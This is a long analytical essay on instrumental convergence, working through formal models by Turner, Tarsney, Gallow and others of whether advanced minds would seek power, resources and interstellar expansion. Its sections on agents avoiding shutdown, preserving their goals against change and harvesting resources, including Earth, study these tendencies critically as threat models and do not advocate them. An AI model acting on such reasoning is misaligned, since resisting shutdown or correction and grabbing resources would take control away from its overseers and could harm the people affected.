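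These figures are for a project that is faster and needs far more resources than Bostrom's, which requires only one successful probe. A single fission probe moving at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, which the Sun gives off in roughly a millionth of a second. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go straight to distant galaxies because a longer trip adds collision risk but requires no more energy, since the probe just coasts for longer. Two or three generations of probes would then be enough to reach every star within range.

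Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between the galaxies as the weakest part of their probe design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculated that about 30 probes would have to set out for each of the most distant galaxies for one to have a good chance of arriving. But the number rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, their formula would require several hundred trillion probes per galaxy. They accept that this would make it difficult to get beyond the local group of galaxies. Dust would matter much less to a mind that moved between neighbouring stars at lower speeds.

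Their work gives good support to Bostrom's claim that a mind that already had the technology would need few resources to launch probes. The energy needed is so small compared with what a star provides that the conclusion would hold even if some of the estimates were far off. However, about seven-eighths of the galaxies within reach of the fission probes are more than two billion light years away, so trips to them at half the speed of light would take more than four billion years.

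### Impatient minds

Many agents care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Suppose a mind multiplies the value of a benefit by some number d, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. A more impatient mind has a lower d. A benefit worth G that arrives after t years is worth G × d<sup>t</sup> to the mind today.

Any mind that discounts the future may seem bound to stop expanding at some point. Nothing travels faster than light, so a growing sphere can take in new matter at a rate that rises only with roughly the square of the time since launch. The discount factor d<sup>t</sup> shrinks exponentially and eventually outweighs this growth. Matter the mind will acquire in 100 million years is therefore worth almost nothing to it today.

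Bostrom replies that the cost of acquiring that matter also lies far in the future, and so is worth almost nothing today either. Impatience shrinks costs and gains alike, "modulo a constant factor". That factor matters because a mind pays for a probe at launch and gets nothing back until the probe arrives. Suppose that a launch T years from now will cost C, and that the probe will bring a gain of G when it arrives t years later. Today the cost is worth C × d<sup>T</sup> and the gain is worth G × d<sup>T+t</sup>. Dividing both by d<sup>T</sup> gives a simple rule, which is to launch only if

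G × d<sup>t</sup> > C

The launch date, T, has dropped out, so if a launch is worthwhile now, an equally good one will be worthwhile in 100 million years. Bostrom is therefore right that discounting does not make a mind stop launching. But the travel time, t, remains, so discounting can still prevent the first launch.

A probe travelling at half the speed of light needs 8.5 years to reach a star 4.25 light years away. A mind with d = 0.97 values a gain that far in the future at about 77 per cent of the same gain now, so it should launch if the gain is more than about 1.3 times the cost. A mind with d = 0.5 values it at only about 0.3 per cent, so the gain would have to be more than 360 times the cost.

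The second mind could make just as much use of the star's matter as the first, and its probe would take just as few resources. But Bostrom's claim that even a slight gain would justify the launch does not hold for the second mind, though a large gain might still justify it. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching one fission probe takes about 10<sup>21</sup> joules, including the launcher's losses. If the probe reached a star like the Sun and spent 31 years building a swarm of collectors there, the second mind would discount the energy by a factor of nearly a trillion. Even after that discount, the finished swarm would make up for the energy of the launch in about three months. So if the pi calculator had d = 0.5, it might well send a probe, since it could use all that energy at the star. An equally impatient paperclip maker would have little reason to, because one more test of its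 paperclips is worth so little to it even without the delay.

The homebody would have to wait longer than either, because it can't benefit from a distant computer until the results get home. A radio message from a star 4.25 light years away would add another 4.25 years. With d = 0.97, the homebody would keep about 68 per cent of the value instead of 77. From 1,000 light years away, the message's travel time alone would reduce the value to less than a trillionth. Nearly all the benefit of the homebody's first probe would therefore have to come from nearby stars, however many others the probe's descendants eventually reached.

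Impatience is even more of an obstacle to Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights between galaxies. At half the speed of light, a galaxy a million light years away is two million years' travel from home. To value the gain at even half its full worth after that wait, a mind would have to discount by no more than about one part in three million each year. A mind with d = 0.97 might fill its own galaxy in short hops, each of which returned the resources it used within a few decades, but never find another galaxy worth the trip. The argument for expansion thus holds for fairly impatient minds as far as the nearest stars, but extends to the whole reachable universe only for a mind that hardly discounts at all.

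### Cheap technology and no established rivals

Bostrom himself says the argument may fail for agents that cannot easily acquire distant resources or turn them into something useful. They may do better to use the resources they already have nearby. Humans are still in this position. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly start a small mining operation on Mercury today, but that this would be very expensive and is unlikely to happen.

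This condition is harder to meet because the technology also has to be worth developing. A mind that already has a self-replicating probe needs only a slight reason to launch it, but one that hasn't invented the probe also needs a reason to do the research. Bostrom accepts that a singleton might not develop a technology if it had no use for it, if development took too many resources, or if a very high discount rate discouraged the investment. He expects advanced manufacturing to be useful for an extremely wide range of goals, so many minds might develop most of what a probe requires for other reasons. The pi calculator, for example, would want better factories to build better computers, but the paperclip maker could finish its work with wire and pliers and might never come close to building a probe.

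The other condition is that no rival of similar power has already claimed the resources within reach, since a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence unsure whether it had powerful rivals would face strategic questions that nobody yet fully understands, and that these might significantly qualify his conclusions. Few minds could be sure, because light from a galaxy a billion light years away shows it as it was a billion years ago, and a probe could have left since then. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Earth by now from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. So even a mind that faced no opposition on its own planet might have to decide whether to launch probes without knowing who else had done so.

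## Proofs that most goals favour more resources and options

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in ordinary language, so it is hard to tell which goals and situations their claims cover. Several researchers have since proved similar claims in simple mathematical models. They had to define a goal, a resource or an option, and what "most goals" means, so a reader can check whether a mind deciding to settle the galaxy would fit the definitions. In each model, a single agent chooses perfectly and faces no rival with plans of its own.

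### Harvesting places an agent does not care about

The model closest to expansion through space comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide a universe into regions and make these assumptions:

- Each region is always in one of a finite number of states. At every time step the agent takes one action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action.
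- The agent has a stock of resources, which it can divide among the regions. What it puts into a region determines what it can do there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones or merely require them. In every region the agent can always do nothing, which requires none.
- Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources.
- The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region, U = U<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + … + U<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>n</sub>), where s<sub>i</sub> is the state in which region i ends up. Nothing before the final state counts.
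- The agent can foresee the result of every action, and it picks the best plan available.

"Resources" can include technology as well as matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by supposing that an agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until the agent has obtained and used the resources needed to get there.

An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's term in the sum is the same whatever state the region is in. The homebody is indifferent to every region except its own. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for harvesting a region that gives back everything the agent puts in, plus something extra. The main theorem concerns a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the plan needs only resources the agent was not using elsewhere, and the extra resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it ever could without them,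 then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is because any plan that leaves the region alone does worse in the other regions and no better in that one.

If the extra resources are of no use, only a weaker theorem applies. At least one optimal plan involves harvesting the region, but a plan that leaves it alone may be just as good. This is the case for a homebody that already has the quiet garden it wants.

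Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the homebody's region contains four 0s and a distant region contains four digits. Without the distant region, the homebody has to burn two of its own 0s to turn the other two into 1s. With the energy from burning all four distant digits, it can turn all four of its 0s into 1s, so every optimal plan burns all the distant digits.

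A further theorem covers agents that care a little about the region they might harvest. They will still harvest it if they gain more elsewhere than the difference in value between the region's best and worst possible states. Suppose the homebody also values leaving the distant region untouched as much as 1.5 extra 1s at home. It will still burn the distant digits, because 4 is more than 2 + 1.5. If it valued the untouched region at 2.5, it would leave the digits alone.

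In the original Bit Universe, no agent leaves a region alone. An agent that cares about a region turns some of its digits into 1s and burns most of the others, and an agent that doesn't care burns nearly all of them. This is because Benson-Tilsen and Soares considered only agents that value 1s. Their general theorem also covers agents that prefer a region untouched, and it shows how strong that preference must be for the agent to leave the region alone.

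Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who expects powerful agents to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. An agent that can harvest many regions has no reason to skip one just because the others are richer. It will skip a region only if harvesting it uses more resources than it yields, and they doubt that this is true of the Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, a mind that has already settled a thousand star systems should settle the next one if doing so yields more resources than it uses, so long as more resources still help it.

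Some of the assumptions fit interstellar travel badly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. But their formal definition requires every time step to return what the agent put in. A probe uses up its launch energy years before it can collect any at its destination. Launching one is therefore a cheap lunch only if a single time step covers the whole voyage and the mind had no other use for the energy in the meantime. The second condition might hold for a mind with most of a star's output to spare. The model also assumes that only the final state matters to the agent, so the theorems do not cover minds that discount the future.

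They also do not cover the paperclip maker, which wants exactly 32 paperclips in total. Whether 32 paperclips in one region are good or bad therefore depends on how many the other regions contain. No sum of separate terms, one for each region, can represent that goal.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked at options instead of resources. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward at each step, which depends on the state it is in. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor g for each step, just as an impatient mind discounts by d for each year of delay. The power of a state s is

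((1 − g) / g) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can get from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The fraction at the front converts the total over all future steps into an average per step.

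In their main example, which Thorstad describes as a choice between rooms, the agent can shut down for ever, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It cannot reverse this choice. Each room has two spots beyond its entrance, and the agent can move between them. In the right room it can also stay in either spot indefinitely, while in the left room it can stay in the lower spot but must leave the upper one at the next step.

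Suppose that the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutting down, the agent gets the same reward for ever, which is 1/2 on average, so the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. From the lower spot on the right, the agent can stay in whichever spot has the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the power of that spot is 2/3. The lower spot on the left has a power between these two, because when the upper spot has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only at every other step. Its power is (2/3 + g/2) / (1 + g), or about 0.59 when g is 0.9.

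These numbers would be different for other goals. If the agent got a reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most goals" that did not depend on a particular set of random rewards. They take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle those rewards among the states in every possible way, and count each distinct result, or relabelling, once.

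Suppose one of the eight states is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. There are eight relabellings, one for each state that could be worth 1. Shutting down is best in one, going left in three and going right in three. In the remaining one, the reward is at the starting point, so it makes no difference where the agent goes.

Left and right tie in that vote, but right wins with some other rewards. Suppose the upper spot on the left is worth 3, one spot on the right is worth 2, and everything else is worth nothing. A patient agent goes right, because on the left it would get the 3 only half the time, for an average of 1.5. If we swap the two rooms' rewards, the agent still goes right, now to get the 3.

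Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many relabellings of the rewards favour going right as favour going left, whatever the rewards and however patient the agent. The room on the right contains a copy of the room on the left, plus an extra option, so whenever going left is better, exchanging the two rooms' rewards makes going right better. Each relabelling that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. Similar reasoning gives the shutdown state less power than the spots in either room. But the theorem compares only two states at a time. The relabellings that put shutdown below left may not be the ones that put left below right, so the whole ranking may not hold for a majority of relabellings.

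Turner and colleagues also proved that, for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, at least as many relabellings favour ending up somewhere else as favour staying in any given state for ever. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most relabellings therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

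These proofs support survival more strongly than expansion. A mind that never left its planet could go on thinking, building and rearranging things there, so it would not be stuck in a single state. A proof that most goals favour launching a probe would have to show that after the launch the mind still had an equivalent of every option it would have had at home, plus others. Whether that is true depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad uses this in his "Dreamland" objection, which offers the agent a large network of harmless states.

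A move that leads to more power may not be the best move. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one path can reach three end states, while another can reach only two of them but gets there sooner. If the rewards are random, the best end state is one of those two in two cases out of three, so the path with less power is the right choice twice as often as the path with more. Settling the galaxy could similarly be a detour for a mind that can already get what it wants from nearby matter.

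Power in this sense also includes things an agent could do but does not know how to do. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, which counts only what the agent knows how to achieve. Suppose there are five end states with random rewards. An agent that moves blindly can expect a reward of 1/2, one that can find three of the end states can expect 3/4, and one that can find all five can expect 5/6. On this measure, a civilisation that cannot yet build a starship gains little from the billions of stars around it.

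Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their proofs assume an agent that, unlike real agents, sees everything that matters in its environment and never makes a mistake. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to other kinds of decision-makers, including ones that learn from their environment, so the tendency does not depend on choosing perfectly.

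### Random goals in a triangle

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, allows for a wider range of goals. His agent can rank final outcomes in any way, so it could be the paperclip maker, and it does not have to add up value region by region or step by step. It moves through a decision tree, a diagram whose branches represent choices and chance events, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point in the tree, the choices still ahead allow it to bring about certain combinations of probabilities for the outcomes, each of which Tarsney calls a lottery. He treats an agent as more powerful when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

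He then considers an agent with random goals. The agent is no more likely to value one outcome than another, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Unlike Gallow, he does not require its attitudes to different outcomes to be independent. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence, which apply when the agent must choose between two positions and one ranks higher on some measure. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strict if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolute if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each must hold for every way of generating random goals that meets his conditions.

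Every lottery over three outcomes, A, B and C, can be drawn as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one outcome is certain. Halfway along the side between A and B, those two outcomes each have a 50 per cent chance, and at the centre all three are equally likely. The lotteries available to an agent form a region of the triangle.

Suppose a mind that stays at home can give any one outcome a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. Its patch is a small triangle around the centre. If launching a probe also let it make C certain, the patch would keep all its old points and gain a spike reaching corner C. A mind that liked C best would launch the probe. One that liked C least would gain nothing from the spike, and Tarsney assumes that an indifferent agent chooses at random. No mind would do worse by launching, and some would do better, so a random mind is more likely than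 not to launch. Having every old option and at least one new one therefore gives strict but not absolute convergence.

Now suppose launching the probe would let the mind give any outcome an 80 per cent chance and each of the others 10 per cent. The small triangle then lies inside a larger one, with space on every side. Whichever outcomes the mind prefers, it can improve on its best lottery at home by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every mind that prefers some outcomes to others will launch the probe, so convergence is absolute. Having more of an all-purpose resource, such as energy, might extend a mind's options in this way.

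Any such mind would accept some risk to get the larger triangle, but how much depends on its goals. Let its favourite outcome be worth 1, its least favourite 0, and the other one b. Staying at home has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.25b, and a successful launch has 0.8 + 0.1b. Suppose that a failed launch leads to the least favourite outcome. If b is 0, the mind should launch as long as the chance of failure is below 37.5 per cent. If b is 1, it should launch only if the chance is below about 17 per cent.

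Tarsney uses these results to support more specific claims, though they are elementary and Gallow has complained that claims about power can come close to being true by definition. A destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and it could usually have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, so survival is nearly always the more powerful option. Free information can only add to an agent's options. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, since few of them help with every possible goal.

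A mind that moved to another star might lose some of its old options and gain different ones. To compare such positions, Tarsney swaps the names of the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards. If one position's patch would fit inside the other's after such a swap, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger patch, though the two choices may be equally likely. For example, staying might give chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes A, B and C. Moving might let the mind choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, in the same order. Moving offers more choice, but a mind that prefers A to B will stay and one that prefers B to A will move. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to stay or move. If the smaller patch fits with space on every side, the agent is more likely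 to choose the position with the larger patch, though it may still choose the other.

### Positions that power cannot rank

Few real choices leave every old option open, so Tarsney asked whether some other measure of power could rank all possible positions. Tarsney proved that none could even with weak convergence.

His proof compares an agent that can rule out one outcome with an agent that can make one outcome more likely. Suppose the first agent can remove any one of ten outcomes, leaving the other nine equally likely, while the second can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, expects a value of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, expects 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second. Tarsney's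 conditions allow nearly all random goals to be easily pleased or nearly all to be hard to please, so nobody can predict which position a random agent will choose without knowing more about where its goals come from.

A mind deciding whether to expand could face much the same choice. Spending everything on defences at home might rule out a disaster, while launching probes might raise the chance of something it wanted very much. An easily pleased mind would build the defences, and one that was hard to please would launch the probes. Knowing that both wanted power would therefore not help us predict what either would do.

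### A galaxy with nobody in the way

Prediction becomes easier as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the example with three outcomes, an agent with absolute power would have the whole triangle as its patch. No agent that maximises expected utility can prefer any other position, because absolute power always lets it choose its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since a small gap in control makes only a small difference to expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks that such power would tempt most agents unless they had very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

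A mind that could take a whole galaxy unopposed comes close to this case. Suppose the possible outcomes are all the ways the galaxy's matter could be arranged. The mind could affect hardly any of that matter from one planet, but it could bring about nearly any arrangement with probes everywhere. A mind with random goals would therefore very probably launch probes if doing so took few resources and carried little risk. The pi calculator would too, because more matter would always let it compute more digits. But the homebody and the paperclip maker might already be able to get almost exactly what they want without leaving home.

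A mind that spread its probes through a galaxy and gained complete control of it would still lose the option of leaving it untouched. This would matter to a mind that valued untouched stars, but hardly at all for most random goals, because an untouched galaxy is only one of a vast number of possible outcomes.

Tarsney also recognises that an agent might dislike seeking power, regardless of what the power would bring. No goal could then be absolutely convergent, since a strong enough dislike can outweigh any benefit. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should consider such a dislike as likely as a liking for power. More power would then still be better in expectation, but he leaves a full analysis for later work.

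The prediction is also much weaker if other minds may also want the galaxy. Power does not always come at someone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But minds that want different things and refuse to give way cannot all have absolute power over the same stars. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do when none of them can hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking it is dangerous and means giving up other good things.

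## Why the proofs may not predict what a mind would do

Gallow also works out what a mind with random goals would choose, but he reaches much weaker conclusions than Tarsney. His three conditions give an observer no reason to expect the mind to prefer one outcome to another, and he asks which acts such desires would make rational.

### Even odds between any two acts

Suppose a mind has one decision left to make, whether to launch a probe or stay at home. Gallow proves that random desires are as likely to favour launching as staying, whatever the two acts would lead to. For any set of desires that favours launching, there is an equally likely set that favours staying, in which every like becomes an equally strong dislike and vice versa. The chance that the mind prefers to launch is therefore 50 per cent whether the probe would win it a galaxy or a pebble, and nobody who accepts Gallow's conditions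 can assume that the mind would rather have the galaxy.

With more than two acts, the odds can be uneven. When the mind can also shut itself down, it launches only if it prefers launching to both staying and shutting down, and it prefers launching to each of them half the time. If those two preferences were independent, it would launch a quarter of the time. The actual probability is at least that high, because a mind that likes launching enough to prefer it to staying will often prefer it to shutting down too. More generally, Gallow shows that a mind with n acts to choose from will pick any given one with a probability of at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

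This minimum applies only if the mind may care about the act itself as well as its outcome. Suppose a mind can bring about any outcome for certain, but can also choose one act with an unpredictable result. If it cares only about outcomes, it will never have a reason to prefer the unpredictable act to all the others, but it could have one if it might also enjoy surprises. Gallow thinks that in real decisions an agent may care about the act itself, since what the agent did is part of what happened.

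The even odds also imply a maximum. Launching cannot beat both its rivals more often than it beats one of them, so its chance is at most 50 per cent. The same limit applies to every act in a one-off choice, so on Gallow's conditions a mind is never more likely than not to perform a particular one-off act. The minimum falls quickly as the list of acts grows, and with ten acts it is only about 0.2 per cent.

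### Three biases

Random desires do make some acts more likely than others, including acts that leave less to chance. If an act might lead to many different outcomes, the mind will probably like some and dislike others, so the act's expected utility will usually be middling. An act with one certain outcome involves no such averaging, so the mind is more likely to find it the best act available, and also more likely to find it the worst.

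In Gallow's illustration, with three acts and desires that follow a bell curve, the chances are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. His formula also implies that an act with one certain outcome would have a chance of about 40 per cent against two acts that each had four equally likely outcomes. Differences this small are of little use for predicting what a given mind will do. Gallow compares them to the human fondness for round numbers. If someone asked him for a number between one and one billion, he would be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

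A mind with random desires is also more likely to keep them than to change them. Suppose a mind will later choose between two prizes, and can first alter itself so that it would prefer the first. If it alters itself, it will get the first prize; otherwise it can take whichever it now prefers. It may also like or dislike being altered, so there are three outcomes to compare: being altered and getting the first prize, staying the same and getting the first, or staying the same and getting the second. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, the mind will keep its desires two times out of three.

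The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers a mind a different prize each day and ends when the mind takes one. If there are ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being the mind's favourite, so the mind will wait nine times in ten. The 50 per cent maximum allows this because it applies to complete plans, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

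A mind that seeks more choices won't necessarily seek safety. In another of Gallow's games, a mind can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Other things being equal, a mind that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because many more of the possible plans begin with playing.

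Gallow does not discuss space travel, so applying his biases to a probe is an extrapolation. Launching a probe probably leaves more to chance than staying at home, which counts against it, since the probe might hit dust, meet inhabitants or build something its maker never intended. But a mind established at another star can decide what to build there and where to go next, so launching may add later choices, which would count in its favour. The bias towards keeping desires might also count against launching, if distant copies of the mind could come to want something else.

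Even the bias towards having more choices later does not clearly favour launching now. A mind that stays at home today can still launch tomorrow, but it may be unable to recall a probe that has already left. Gallow's results do not settle which of these considerations matters more, because that depends on the details of the decision, and he does not assume that a mind is likely to face any particular decision.

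### The same outcome by different routes

In the earlier example, a mind could give any of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance by staying at home, or an 80 per cent chance by launching a probe. Tarsney's proof implies that every mind that prefers some outcomes to others would launch. Gallow's approach implies that some would not, though both philosophers assume that an observer knows almost nothing about the mind's goals.

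Tarsney and Gallow differ because Tarsney's outcomes don't include how the mind reached them. Outcome A is the same whether or not the mind launched a probe, so the options the mind would have after launching can include every outcome it could have reached at home. For Gallow, getting A with a probe and getting A without one are different outcomes, and a mind may prefer either. There are then six outcomes, three with a launch and three without. Neither set contains the other, so the proof that every mind would launch no longer applies.

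The extra control is still an advantage. If a random mind's desires for the six outcomes follow a bell curve, as Gallow assumes, it would launch in about two cases out of three. Neither philosopher gives this figure, but it follows from Gallow's assumptions. So once the mind is allowed to care how it acts, launching is no longer certain, only somewhat more likely than not.

Gallow is right that real agents can care about what they do as well as what results. But his third condition, that a mind's attitudes to different outcomes are independent, probably exaggerates the effect. The pi calculator cares only about the digits, whether or not it launches probes, so Tarsney's reasoning fits it better. A mind that cared mostly about results and a little about methods would have a probability of launching between two-thirds and one. A strong feeling for or against launching itself would move that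 probability back towards one-half.

If power means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks, then the claim that agents with different ends would all seek power is true by definition, as Gallow complains. Power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends, so an observer who doesn't know them cannot tell what seeking power would look like. Defining power as having more options avoids the tautology, but then power is not always useful, because more options take longer to compare and neighbours may resent an agent that has many more options than they do.

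Tarsney's own definition does not depend on what the agent wants. He replies that his first results are tautologies only in the sense that all mathematics is, and that they have a practical consequence, which is that the agent is willing to take risks for more power. He compares them to the theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off, which is worth knowing even though information is rarely free.

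This answers the charge of triviality well, since a willingness to take risks is a real prediction about behaviour. It does less to show that the prediction will often apply, because few real choices leave every old option open.

### Avoiding shutdown, and Dreamland

Thorstad objects to using Turner and colleagues' proofs to predict that machines will try to take over the world. He argues that the proofs show at most that agents would avoid shutdown. This would help explain why people could not switch off a machine that already wanted to disempower humanity, but not why the machine wanted to do so.

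A defender of the prediction could say that a mind needs resources to use its options and to stop others from closing them off. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that removing other agents may leave a mind with fewer options because it has fewer agents to deal with. He adds that a mind can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Only the second reply applies to an empty galaxy, where there is nobody to remove. A mind might want to keep its options open and still decide that it had enough of them at home.

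Thorstad uses the Dreamland example to challenge the counting itself. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but can never get out. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, at least as many relabellings of the rewards then favour Dreamland as favour either room. Suppose that every state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The theorem seemed to show that most agents would resist shutdown, but it now seems to show that most would enter Dreamland and carry out these harmless processes for ever.

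If that conclusion is right, teaching such agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them harmless. Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but points out that it gives up the original argument. If a large network of states can be worth no more to an agent than a single state, the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

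A mind that might settle the galaxy could instead build its own Dreamland, a virtual world at home. If every arrangement of matter counts as a separate state, the galaxy still has vastly more states than any computer on one planet could have, so counting states favours leaving. But hardly any mind would care about most of the differences between those arrangements, such as the position of a pebble on an uninhabited moon. Anyone who counts such differences also has to count the sheep in Dreamland. A galaxy's energy could still be useful, so Dreamland does not refute the case for expansion, but it does show that the galaxy's size alone cannot establish it.

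Thorstad also doubts that relabelling goals helps much to predict how a given agent will behave. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of relabellings that favour a crime from half to three-quarters, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one. The relabellings would matter only if he could easily have had those other values, and he thinks his upbringing and capacity for moral learning make this implausible. He expects something similar of a superintelligent machine with reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

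His example works because people know quite a lot about how humans acquire values. They know nothing comparable about a mind of unknown origin, so treating the relabellings as equally likely, as Tarsney essentially does, may be a fair way to express their ignorance. But the resulting odds describe what an observer knows, not how minds come about, so even one good clue about a mind's origin could overturn them.

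### More than nothing, or more than enough

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a gap in Bostrom's informal argument. Bostrom claims that acquiring resources would promote nearly any goal. One natural reading is that acquiring resources would make success more likely, but this doesn't specify the baseline for comparison.

Sharadin gives the example of Artie, an academic who wants tenure. Artie's chance of getting it is 95 per cent if Artie publishes regularly, 75 per cent if sporadically and 0.1 per cent if never. Artie is already very likely to publish regularly, so the overall chance of tenure before any decision is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower that chance, although it would be far better than never publishing. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

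Whether extreme wealth promotes a goal therefore depends on the alternative. It plausibly promotes nearly every goal better than having no resources would, but a mind will rarely have to choose between those two. For many goals, extreme wealth is no better than moderate wealth. A dollar will buy a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars will, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming immensely rich.

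The same comparison matters for expansion. The energy of a neighbouring star may be much more useful than no extra energy, but that does not show that a hundred billion stars would be more useful than one. The pi calculator would benefit from every additional star, while a homebody with a finished garden and strong defences might not benefit even from a second star.

Bostrom could reply that more resources nearly always help a little, if only by allowing another check that the goal has been achieved. This would restore some of the goals that Sharadin excludes, on a definition that counts any increase in probability. But Sharadin suspects that such reasons would usually be extremely weak, and almost any reason not to launch will outweigh a very weak reason to launch. Sharadin's objection does not weaken Tarsney's or Gallow's proofs, which always compare an act with its alternatives.

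### Would a mind keep its goal?

Settling a galaxy would take a very long time, so a prediction that a mind will do it also depends on whether the mind keeps its original goals. Omohundro expects minds to try to keep their goals from changing, and Gallow calls this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for expecting minds to preserve their goals.

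They distinguish between taking suitable means to the ends one has and choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means. Suppose the pi calculator turns itself into a sand counter. It stops computing digits, but it no longer has that goal, so it is not neglecting the means to any goal it has. On this view, abandoning a goal never breaks the rule that a mind should take the necessary means to its ends.

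In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a defender of the paper accepts that a mind might refuse to change its goal if it believed the change would lead it to do wrong. But the instrumental convergence thesis does not assume that there are objective moral truths, so its supporters cannot rely on them to make this objection.

A better reply from critics is that changing a goal is itself an act. The pi calculator would have to decide on the change while it still wanted digits, and it could foresee that it would compute fewer of them as a sand counter. Whatever makes it choose acts that lead to more digits would also make it reject this one. Gallow's example with the two prizes works the same way, because the mind judges the change by the desires it has beforehand.

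This seems enough to predict what any mind would do if it cares about the distant future and chooses by expected utility. Southan and colleagues may be right that such a mind could drop its goal without violating any rule of rationality, but it would still usually choose to keep it. Their conclusion is more plausible for a mind that cares only about what it does today, since that mind has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. But it would also have little interest in sending a probe that took centuries to arrive.

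### One mind and many minds

The case for expansion is strongest for minds like the pi calculator, which care about results, can always use more matter and have no objection to launching probes. If such a mind could take the galaxy safely and with little effort, none of these objections gives it a reason not to. The objections weaken predictions more when nobody knows the mind's goals. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but a claim about every advanced mind needs a much higher probability.

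Even when an act is unlikely for any one mind, it can be very likely that at least one of many minds will choose it. Suppose that 20 minds, whose goals are random and independent, each make a one-off choice among three acts, one of which is launching a probe. By Gallow's minimum, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of launching, so the chance that none does is at most 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent. The same limit applies to the chance that none stays at home, if staying is another of the three acts.

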